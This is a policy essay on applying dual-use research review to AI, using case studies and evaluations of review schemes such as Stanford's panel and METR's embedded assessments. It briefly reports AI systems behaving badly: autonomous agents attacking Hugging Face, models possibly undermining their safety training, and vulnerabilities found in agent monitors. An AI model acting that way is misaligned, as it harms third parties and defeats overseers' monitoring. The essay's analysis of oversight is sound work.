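Universities are the best place for such a committee, because rules designed for companies hardly apply to them. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, notes that the executive order places no new regulatory obligations on higher education. When Republican congressmen Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026, Franklin said it focused only on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The EU's AI Act exempts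 models developed and used solely for scientific research.

A funding condition would therefore fill a gap, provided that enough academic AI papers are dangerous to justify delaying the rest. NSF could test this cheaply by paying a few universities to run AI panels for a year and record which papers the panels changed. It would also need to pay for new staff, because otherwise an office of one or two people would have less time to review pathogen research.

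## Five cases of AI research put through the review procedure

A government could extend the definition of DURC to AI by deleting the words "life sciences". Five cases illustrate what a review committee would then do. Four are real, from 2019 to 2026, and the fifth is invented.

Suppose, generously, that review is compulsory for every developer in every country, whether or not the work involves a listed agent, and that the review committee understands AI. The committee has to decide whether it can reasonably anticipate misuse, and whether someone could do serious harm with the results more or less as they stand. It can step in when researchers propose the work, during the experiments (in AI, mostly training and testing a model), or before they publish a paper or release a model. It can use only what people knew at the time.

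The shortened definition would still cover threats to public health, farming, the environment and national security, a list that suited research on pathogens. It would cover fraud and propaganda only if they were serious enough to threaten one of these.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from the web. In February 2019 it published a paper and the smallest version of the model, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion, because it worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam.

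Misuse was therefore foreseeable by the time of release, but would have been much harder to predict from a research proposal. The researchers planned to train a larger version of an earlier model on more text, and they found only after training that it could also summarize articles and translate a little.

Anyone who could run GPT-2 could produce fake news in seconds, without a laboratory or special materials. But a fake article harms nobody until people read and believe it, and propagandists could already hire writers. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest considering whether malicious people are paying attention to a capability, what skills and resources they would need, and whether the returns are good enough for them to keep using it. GPT-2's returns were poor because its longer texts tended to wander off the subject. A committee that applied the official definition strictly should probably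 have cleared it.

OpenAI instead released the model in stages, with larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, while outside researchers studied how people might misuse it. In its final report OpenAI wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. The delay had already lost most of its effect by November, because in August two recent Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing.

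The critics who thought the precautions unnecessary were right about this model. OpenAI's predictions about misuse were only partly right. In 2022 it reported that people had used GPT-3, the more capable successor, in ways it had not expected, such as to produce spam for dubious medical products.

In hindsight, the staged release looks better as practice for handling more dangerous systems. Whittlestone and Ovadya argued at the time that if much more dangerous systems were likely to arrive soon, it could be worth developing publication rules early, whether or not current systems needed them. OpenAI still releases some abilities in stages. In September 2026 it said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of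 IPOs* (2026).

### A drug-discovery model with its goal reversed

Software at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, proposed 40,000 probably lethal molecules in under six hours. Urbina and colleagues described the exercise in a 2022 paper, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. They wrote that they had never considered misuse until a Swiss institute that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited them to a conference on the subject.

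Whether that misuse was reasonably foreseeable depends on the reviewers' expertise. A chemical weapons expert would probably have thought of it within minutes, but a committee of drug chemists might have missed it for as long as the company did, because every proposal would have described a tool for making medicines safer.

Deleting "life sciences" from the definition makes little difference here, since drug discovery is arguably a life science. The work fell outside the 2014 procedure because none of the fifteen listed agents was a nerve agent. The funding condition might have been met, since the company had NIH grants to develop its software.

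The exercise was over too quickly for any committee to review it in time. It needed no grant application, new equipment or delivery of materials, and the computer had finished by morning, whereas a university might take a month to arrange a meeting.

The route to harm was not very direct. To turn a predicted molecule into a weapon, someone would have to work out how to make it, obtain chemicals that governments watch closely, and avoid poisoning themselves. The predictions could also be wrong. A government weapons programme could do all this more easily than a terrorist could, but it would need the help less. Experts might well disagree about whether the exercise met the definition.

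Urbina and colleagues left the molecules out of their paper. They suggested that companies offer such models through an online service with a waiting list, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3, and that the field set up a hotline for reporting misuse. These are sensible precautions, but much of the toxicity data and software that a misuser would need was already public. Publishing the paper did at least warn other chemists, who presumably had not considered how their own software could be misused either.

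### Cryptographic weaknesses found by unreleased models

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on. Both made the discovery while testing unreleased models. Because the weaknesses are mathematical, they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

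This case fits the definition of DURC best of the four real ones. A weakness in widely used cryptography is a matter of national security, and by the summer the companies had good reason to expect one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described two attacks its researchers had found with an earlier model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, but a company with those results could expect a stronger model to find something worse.

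Outsiders cannot tell how direct the route to harm is. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. This could mean that an attack would take an enormous amount of computing, or only that hardly anyone knows how to carry one out.

Before the tests began, a committee could have usefully decided who would see the results, how to store them and whom to tell. It would have had less reason to forbid the tests. The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence for her claim, though they have not said whether the weaknesses were the same.

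They then voluntarily did much of what the 2014 procedure would have required. They reported the findings to the US government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and restricted access, which is roughly the kind of withholding the advisory board could not secure for the H5N1 papers. On 2 December the government urged organizations to move to newer encryption standards, which rely on different mathematics. Eight large technology companies backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027.

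A model that has found a weakness once may find it again for anyone who asks, so withholding the paper is not enough, and the companies are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models. This differs from virology, where a researcher who keeps a method secret does not usually also sell a machine that could rediscover it.

Secrecy has a drawback even here, because other organizations must decide how urgently to replace their systems without knowing which algorithms are weak. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the statement as a strong sign that no catastrophe is imminent. That reading is reassuring, but it could also persuade a busy hospital to delay replacing its systems for a year.

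### An open-weight model trained without hacking material

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. The company had removed material related to hacking from the training data and the exercises used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but kept general coding material. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

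Misuse was easy to anticipate because British and American government testers had already examined the previous model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the testers found K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

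The period between a model's launch and the publication of its weights is a natural time for review. It was eleven days as planned for K3 and twelve for K3.1 Pro, which is long enough for some tests but far too short for a review on anything like the timetable of the 2014 procedure.

Moonshot also measured the effect of its precaution on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained with the hacking material solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. Removing the material therefore reduced the new model's improvement over K3 from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7, or by about a sixth.

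The route to harm is more direct than in the other cases because anyone with suitable hardware can use the model to look for flaws in software. Moonshot replies that defenders can do this too, and that open models let more organizations check old software that nobody has looked at for years.

A review committee might still have approved the release. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's rival open model had scored 85.7% on the same test, so blocking K3.1 Pro would have denied attackers little. But the next developer can make the same argument. If every developer promises only to stay behind the frontier, open models can keep getting better at hacking for as long as the frontier does.

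Before release, the committee could have asked for more thorough filtering, or for tests of how easily someone could train the missing skill back in. It could also have recommended offering the model only through Moonshot's own website, where the company can watch for abuse and block users who abuse the model. Since 4 November nobody has been able to do any of this for the copies already downloaded. A month is too short to know whether the release has done harm.

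In practice, Moonshot made the decision. AsiaOne reports that in October the Chinese government proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware and restricting the export of tools for finding software flaws. If the final rules treated a foreign download as an export, China would have its own review at the release stage.

### An invented paper on cheaper training

Suppose a university group finds a change to the standard training recipe that gives a model the same abilities with 30% less computing. The change works on text, code and images, and the researchers have no particular use in mind. They want to publish it at a conference.

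A committee would rightly clear the paper. Nobody could name a specific misuse or do serious harm with the recipe as it stands, although cheaper training helps bad people along with everyone else. The only precaution a plan could include would be keeping the result secret, which would hurt academic researchers most.

The difficulty is that improvements of this kind multiply. Three would let a developer train the same model with about 34% (0.7³) of the original computing, making training 2.9 times as efficient. Moonshot has reported a similar gain, saying that changes to K3's design, training methods and data made its training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

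General improvements also seem to account for most of K3.1 Pro's skill at hacking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* credits much larger-scale reinforcement learning, across hundreds of subjects, with gains "in every domain". About five-sixths of the improvement in hacking remained after the hacking material was filtered out, though some of that material may have slipped through. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports the company's explanation that part of the skill came from security content embedded in general training data. Even so, a committee that blocked every paper about hacking and approved every paper about training would have missed much of the research that made the model dangerous.

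Grinbaum and Adomaitis want research on powerful generative AI classified as DURC, partly because they worry about "unknown unknowns", misuses of language models that current tests don't detect. But the definition of DURC covers only misuse that can be reasonably anticipated, which excludes misuse that nobody foresees. To include it, a government would have to drop that requirement, and the committee would then have to review most of machine learning.

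### Copies, materials and late surprises

Someone who reads how to make a flu virus more contagious still needs the virus, a laboratory, practical skill and several months without an accident. These obstacles give a biology committee a margin for error. A person who downloads a model's weights already has the finished product and can copy it for almost nothing.

Running the copy costs money. K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Smaller models need much less. But anyone can rent the hardware for K3 by the hour, unlike a high-containment laboratory.

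The obstacles remain when the harm is physical. The drug company's molecules existed only on a computer, so an attacker would have faced much the same difficulties as one with a stolen virology paper. AI therefore differs most from biology when the attack can take place entirely on computers, as with hacking and codebreaking.

A biology committee can also act early with more confidence, because researchers who propose to make a virus spread between mammals state the dangerous result in advance. Neither the GPT-2 proposal nor the drug company's contained anything comparable. If a dangerous ability appears only after training, an AI committee that approves the proposal also needs to review the finished model. The 2014 procedure required researchers to report unexpected results, but it relied on researchers to notice them.

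AI reviewers have one advantage, which is that developers can measure what a precaution achieves by training a version of the model without it, as Moonshot did. Virologists would not normally make a more dangerous virus just to find out how much safer the other one was. But the comparison creates a risk, because the unfiltered weights now exist and somebody could steal them.

### How long a delay lasts

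The best evidence on how soon others would match a withheld AI result comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compares the date each open model's weights became public with the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index.

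| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

K3.1 Pro was still the leading open model on 3 December, but the first closed model to reach its score had come out 93 days earlier. Other estimates of the lag are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks a model can handle. For hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026).

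Under the 2014 procedure, a professor could wait up to 150 days between the committee's decision and an approved plan. Four of the five open models in the table caught up in less time. If a closed model's developer waited 150 days and its competitors did not, a competitor might release the weights of an equally capable model first.

The comparison is rough. Companies may have private models that reached the same scores earlier, as Raschka points out, so others could take longer to match a result from an unreleased model. Open-weight developers may also train partly on the output of released closed models, so delaying a closed model could slow them down too. And an average score is a poor guide to when someone will repeat a particular discovery in mathematics.

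The delay needed also depends on the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI gave themselves until the middle of 2027, almost seven months after their announcement, to replace their own cryptography. Most organizations will presumably be slower. A delay that long is risky because someone else could have the same idea in the meantime.

### When publishing helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 paper offers a way to judge whether such a delay is worthwhile. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether it would bring more people to work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

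A software maker can fix an ordinary flaw by sending users an update, but there is no such fix for people's tendency to believe convincing lies.

Shevlane and Dafoe's approach explains the decision about cryptography. A solution exists, but installing it everywhere will take years, and publishing the methods would help attackers in the meantime. Announcing the danger but withholding the details prompts defenders to act while giving attackers little more than a hint. A similar division works for the drug company's paper, because regulators and chemical suppliers needed the warning but had no use for a list of poisons.

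The approach leads to no clear answer on the invented paper, because cheaper training helps both attackers and defenders and there is no specific weakness to fix.

Later writers have extended the argument to open models. Seger and colleagues' *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) doubts that these models bring all the benefits of open-source software, partly because a developer cannot make everyone who has downloaded a model install a correction. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues' *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) replies that an open model's risk should be compared with what misusers can already do without it, and finds that most earlier studies had not measured this extra risk. Given DeepSeek's score, Moonshot could fairly cite this paper in defence of K3.1 Pro, though the score comes from Moonshot's own test.

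Codebreaking research also offers a case for more openness. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking. The world is already replacing its old algorithms, so public attacks now would show which of the new ones deserve trust. Green acknowledged that AI might undermine all the hard problems on which cryptography depends, which would leave nothing safe to move to. The December findings fit the more hopeful scenario, since they do not affect the new American standards. But they also show the limit of the argument, because while the old algorithms remain in use, a published attack on them helps attackers first.

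### What the procedure would do with each case

The results below assume that review binds everyone. The last column drops that assumption and considers only a condition attached to US federal money.

| Case | Was misuse foreseeable? | Was the route to harm direct? | Where review could have acted | Result | Would a US funding condition reach it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | Yes, once trained | Quick to use, but limited harm | Release | Catches it at release if it reads the definition loosely; probably a false alarm | Probably not |
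| Drug-discovery model | By a weapons expert | Only partly | Paper | Catches it too late, after the exercise | Possibly, through NIH grants |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Yes | Probably, but outsiders cannot tell | Test plan, paper and release of the model | Catches it in time | Only through federal contracts |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Training data and release | Catches it if review comes before the weights are public; too late afterwards | No |
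| Cheaper training (invented) | Only in general terms | No | Nowhere useful | Misses its contribution to later dangers | Yes, but the committee would clear it |

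## The record of review designed for AI research

Since 2020 a university, a large conference, several companies and a few groups of outside assessors have tried ways of checking AI research or models for possible harm. None copied the DURC procedure, so their experience is a fair test of whether a redesign avoids its weaknesses. Under DURC, life-sciences reviewers flagged few projects, and nobody knew how many they missed. The criteria for triggering a review were poor, reviewers disagreed with one another, and some researchers resented them.

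### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

American ethics boards protect the people who take part in a study, and under federal rules they are supposed to ignore the long-range effects of the knowledge it produces. Most AI research therefore never reaches them. In 2020 Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap for projects funded by its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The paper *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year.

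Applicants send their proposal with a statement, usually about a page long, on the project's risks to society and what they will do about them. HAI first chooses the proposals it wants to fund on their merits. At least two professors then read each of these and score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores. It can approve a project, send it back with questions or, as a last resort, recommend against funding it. HAI makes the final decision but releases no money until the panel has finished.

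In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large ones and ten of the 35 small "seed" grants. It eventually supported every project, although at least one member wanted to veto several.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their design. Interviews with 16 researchers suggest that this figure is too high. Only four could name a specific change they had made, though one of them had rebuilt the whole research question around privacy. Six others were too early in their projects to name a change but expected one.

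The first year also produced a rough measure of how often researchers overlook possible misuse of their own work. Researchers mentioned misuse in 10 of the 35 seed proposals, and the panel raised it in eight more. The researchers had therefore overlooked it in eight of the 18 projects where somebody saw a danger, or 44%. The life-sciences system never had such a measure, although its 2014 DURC procedure also began with the scientist's own assessment.

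However, most of the dangers were far milder than a pandemic. A typical worry was that employers might use a stress sensor to spy on their staff. Also, nobody checked what the panel itself had overlooked.

The scheme has lasted, and Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation (NSF) that the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million. Reviewers identified a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of HAI projects. A category that broad would be useless for deciding which proposals to review, but the panel doesn't have to choose because it reads every proposal HAI wants to fund. This is possible because the panel handles only about 30 proposals a year. Bernstein and colleagues thought that with hundreds of proposals, staff would have to screen out the harmless half first.

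One of the later projects was an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, much like the software that a drug company adapted to design nerve agents. The examples on Stanford's form helped the researchers see that their tool could be misused. They promised to publicize its proper uses and monitor who used it. The panel encouraged them to do more, so they consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They went back to the panel, which began work on a framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is the scheme's best result on serious misuse, but it also shows that a university panel can identify a danger and have no other body to refer it to.

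Researchers seem to like the process. Everyone who answered the survey was willing to go through it again, although 37% of those whose proposals had not been sent back would do so only if they had to. Their main complaint was a lack of guidance. In the survey of language researchers by Kaffee and colleagues, only 37.5% felt positive about the support their institutions gave them on misuse, so the wish for more help may be fairly common.

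But everyone in the Stanford survey had passed the review, and some had applied to the programme because of it, so the survey cannot show how researchers would react to a panel that refused one project in ten. Engineers were the most hesitant about letting the panel reject a proposal, and one who went through several rounds of questions called the last of them "busy work".

Bernstein and colleagues also left open whether two groups of panelists would raise the same concerns about the same proposal. They thought the level of concern would probably be similar, but recommended a proper study.

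### Impact statements and ethics review at NeurIPS

When NeurIPS began requiring impact statements in 2020, it also set up an ethics review. Technical reviewers could flag papers that raised ethical concerns, and ethics advisers then read the flagged papers that were otherwise good enough to accept. They read 13 of about 9,400 submissions that year. The organizers rejected four of the 13 on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as removing a problematic dataset or discussing the risks more clearly.

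Review therefore made a difference to at least 11 of the 13 papers. Similarly, P3CO review handled only four projects but changed or stopped all of them. In both cases, the number reviewed depended on someone else noticing a problem first, and nobody at NeurIPS checked a sample of unflagged papers to see what the technical reviewers had missed. Most of those reviewers were experts in machine learning with no particular knowledge of misuse.

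The conference published a code of ethics in 2023, and reviewers can still flag papers for specialists to read. But the specialists also deal with privacy, consent and bias, so even a complete count of flags would be a poor measure of dangerous research.

Self-written statements have a poor record elsewhere. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes an experiment in which a British research council asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list the risks of their projects. Most listed minor ones, such as laboratory safety. Stanford had the same trouble at first, because researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. It then required them to say what they would do about each risk, which is harder to do with a standard sentence.

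The two schemes also differ in timing. By the time authors submit a paper, they have collected the data and trained the model, so a reviewer can change little besides the text and what goes online with it. Even at Stanford, one researcher said the panel's comments on data collection came too late because the data had already been gathered.

NeurIPS has experience measuring disagreement between review committees. In 2021 the organizers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about 23% of them. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. That experiment covered judgments of scientific quality. Nobody seems to have run one on ethics flags, though it would be easy to do with the same software.

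### Review inside companies

Companies have published very little about how they review their own papers. According to the 2019 statement quoted by Whittlestone and Ovadya, Google considers the scale of the possible benefit and harm, how unusual the work is, and what could reduce the risk. It has not said how many papers this review has changed, delayed or stopped.

Most of what has become public concerns other motives. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics", and that in at least three cases it had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. Margaret Mitchell, who then helped lead the company's ethics research, warned that such interference could amount to censorship. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months, largely for competitive reasons.

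When a company delays a paper, outsiders therefore can't tell whether it was protecting the public or its profits. Whittlestone and Ovadya foresaw this problem and wanted established procedures so that laboratories could not cite the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. A university committee has less to gain from secrecy than a company does.

Companies have explained more about how they decide to release models. According to its list of its work, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed how OpenAI had checked its gpt-oss models before releasing their weights, and published a summary in October 2025. The review gave outsiders some reason to trust OpenAI's result. But a company that chooses which decisions to explain will probably choose the ones that make it look good.

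### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the second half of 2026, two companies began letting outside assessors work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, though METR has no power to give Anthropic orders.

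Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. A Ukrainian news article, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), sets out these terms. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

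OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assesses an agreed subject, and OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and to delay publication.

The terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, are the best documented. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December on the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI approves the staff and decides every request for more access. Transluce can report publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI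 uses only internally.

That last restriction is serious. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Its example is an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. Apollo says that nobody could have caught the problem by testing the final version of a model. Under Transluce's terms, a finding about a model at that stage of internal use would reach the board committee but not the public.

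Apollo Research has a longer assignment. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own safety training or that of their successors. The staff may explain publicly how the conditions limited their work.

Several researchers think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that the access falls short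 of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like".

How evaluators should be paid is also unsettled. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing and equipment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. A firm with that much at stake in a partnership may find it harder to publish bad news about its partner than a nonprofit that takes no fee.

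### What METR has found so far

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, while OpenAI's assessors have only just started. METR's reviews are the best evidence of what outside assessors can achieve.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the models had become too capable for most of the company's tests. After the first version of the review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report. Separately, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

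In October 2026 METR reviewed another of Anthropic's risk reports. It agreed that the risk was low, but found the report inadequate for ruling out misalignment, in which models pursue aims nobody intended. Readers therefore learned both METR's conclusion and how weak Anthropic's evidence was.

METR has also been frank about the limits of its methods. When it reviewed Anthropic's October 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models, it had to assume on many points that Anthropic was answering in good faith. METR said that its own practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. A reviewer's clearance is much more useful when the reviewer admits that the check might have missed something. Health agencies never published anything as candid about their DURC reviews.

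A report that METR published on 5 November 2026 tested the redaction rules. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week assessment in which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff conducted about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It may have had good reasons, since details of how to speed up AI development would help its competitors and perhaps less careful developers. But readers have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust, even though the permitted categories of redaction were supposed to be narrow.

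All this work concerns models and the companies that build them. METR would not normally see a university paper on how to remove a model's safeguards, and neither company has said that its assessors will check research papers before publication.

### How the schemes compare

"Answered" in the table means that there is evidence a scheme avoids the weakness, and "repeated" means that there is evidence it shares it.

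| Scheme | Few flags, misses unknown | Bad trigger | Inconsistent reviewers | Resentment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford's panel | Untested: many flags, but nobody rechecks approved projects | Answered, for one funder: it reads every project chosen for a grant | Untested | Answered, in a year with no refusals |
| NeurIPS ethics review | Repeated | Repeated: a technical reviewer must notice the problem | Untested | Repeated in 2020; the conference then asked for less |
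| Company review of papers | Repeated: no published counts | Untested: criteria mostly private | Untested | Repeated, at Google |
| METR at Anthropic | Untested: METR warned in 2025, before it had this access, that a developer could game its reviews | Answered: assessors are there during development | Untested | Untested |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Untested | Repeated: OpenAI decides what they may examine | Untested | Untested |

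Redesigning review for AI research has improved the trigger, the rule for what gets reviewed, more than any other part. Stanford and Anthropic both avoided having to choose by giving reviewers access to everything within a limited area. This works for 30 grants a year or a single company, but a reviewer responsible for all of American AI research would still have to choose what to review.

The column on consistency is the most disappointing because it would be the easiest to fill in. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, argued in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that outside assessors' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as their access. OpenAI's four assessors cannot currently show whether reviewers would agree, because they are studying different subjects. If two of them examined the same safety claim separately,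 the public would learn how much the verdict depends on the assessor.

### Whether a redesigned scheme is still the DURC model

Critics can object that a scheme that avoids the DURC model's weaknesses usually no longer follows that model. The model has five parts: the definition, the trigger, the local committee, the funding condition, and the expectation that authors consider misuse before publishing.

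METR's team at Anthropic has none of the five features. It comes from outside, has no grant to withhold, and looks for dangers in models that a company may never release. The roles in publication are also reversed, because the reviewers want to publish and the organization under review decides what to remove. Anthropic itself compared the arrangement with banking. If such teams work well, their success won't be evidence that DURC oversight is a sound model for AI research.

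The objection is weaker against Stanford's panel, which has the local committee and funding condition that supporters praise in life-sciences oversight. The panel dropped the list of agents and broadened the definition to cover any harm to society, and researchers still cooperated. That counts against the critics' claim that removing the faults means losing the institutions.

However, Bernstein and colleagues compare their panel mainly with the boards that protect human subjects. They did not need to rely on biosecurity's credibility, and another university could copy their panel without knowing about DURC. Their success supports tying review committees to funding, and the DURC procedure is only one example of that approach.

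The toxicity project suggests that the life-sciences model could still add a federal agency for universities to work with. Stanford's researchers looked for official advice about a serious danger and found it inadequate. The 2014 procedure required a university to notify a federal agency and agree with it on a plan by a deadline. A Stanford panel backed by such an agency would have three features of the old system and could reasonably be called related to DURC oversight. NeurIPS shares only the expectation about publishing, which was the least binding part of the model.

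### Governance as an experiment

Many cells in the table are marked "untested" because hardly anyone set up these schemes to learn from them. Sam Weiss Evans and colleagues made the same complaint about biology in *Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance* (*Science*, 2020). They wrote that people keep trying new ways to prevent the misuse of biology but seldom evaluate or compare them, so experience does not accumulate. They proposed treating each new arrangement as an experiment. Its designers would state their assumptions about how science and security work, try the arrangement, assess the results and revise it.

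Whittlestone and Ovadya had asked for something similar in AI a year earlier, with conferences and laboratories trying different approaches to publication and sharing the results. Stanford did this fairly well in the first year of its review, but the companies have mostly not shared their results.

A trial could test whether review by a panel makes AI research safer than a written statement alone does. A funder would ask all applicants for a statement and also send a random half of the projects to a panel. A year later, experts who did not know which projects the panel had reviewed would judge whether each project had the safeguards it needed. Their judgments would be better evidence than researchers' own reports of whether the review had influenced them. The funder should be able to take an obviously dangerous project out of the trial and review it at once.

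The same trial could measure all four weaknesses:

- For misses, the experts would count the dangerous projects that the panel had approved.
- For the trigger, the panel would also read some projects that a proposed rule would exempt, and record how many it wanted to change.
- For consistency, the funder would send some projects to two panels.
- For resentment, it would survey the researchers whom the panel had delayed or refused, and count how many took their next proposal elsewhere.

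Measuring consistency requires the fewest projects. If two panels each judged the same 100 projects and disagreed about 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of disagreement would run from about 13% to 29%, which is precise enough to distinguish a fairly reliable process from one close to a coin toss.

Showing that the panel makes research safer would take far more projects. Suppose that 10% of projects without a panel lack a safeguard they need, and that a panel would cut this to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the trial would need about 860 projects, half with a panel and half without. At Stanford's rate of about 32 projects a year, that would take about 27 years.

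NSF could find enough projects much faster, particularly if other funders joined in. A conference could find enough in one year, since NeurIPS received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025, but its trial would test only review at the end of a project. The most dangerous projects may also be too rare for either trial to show much about how reviewers handle them, so evaluators would have to test the reviewers on invented cases, with some serious dangers hidden among ordinary proposals.

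Randomized trials are unsuitable for some decisions, such as whether to release the most capable open models. A funder can correct a mistake about a grant by adding conditions the following year, but nobody can recall open weights, so it would be reckless to release a random half of these models without review. Evaluators could instead have two teams separately review every such model before release and publish how often the teams disagreed.
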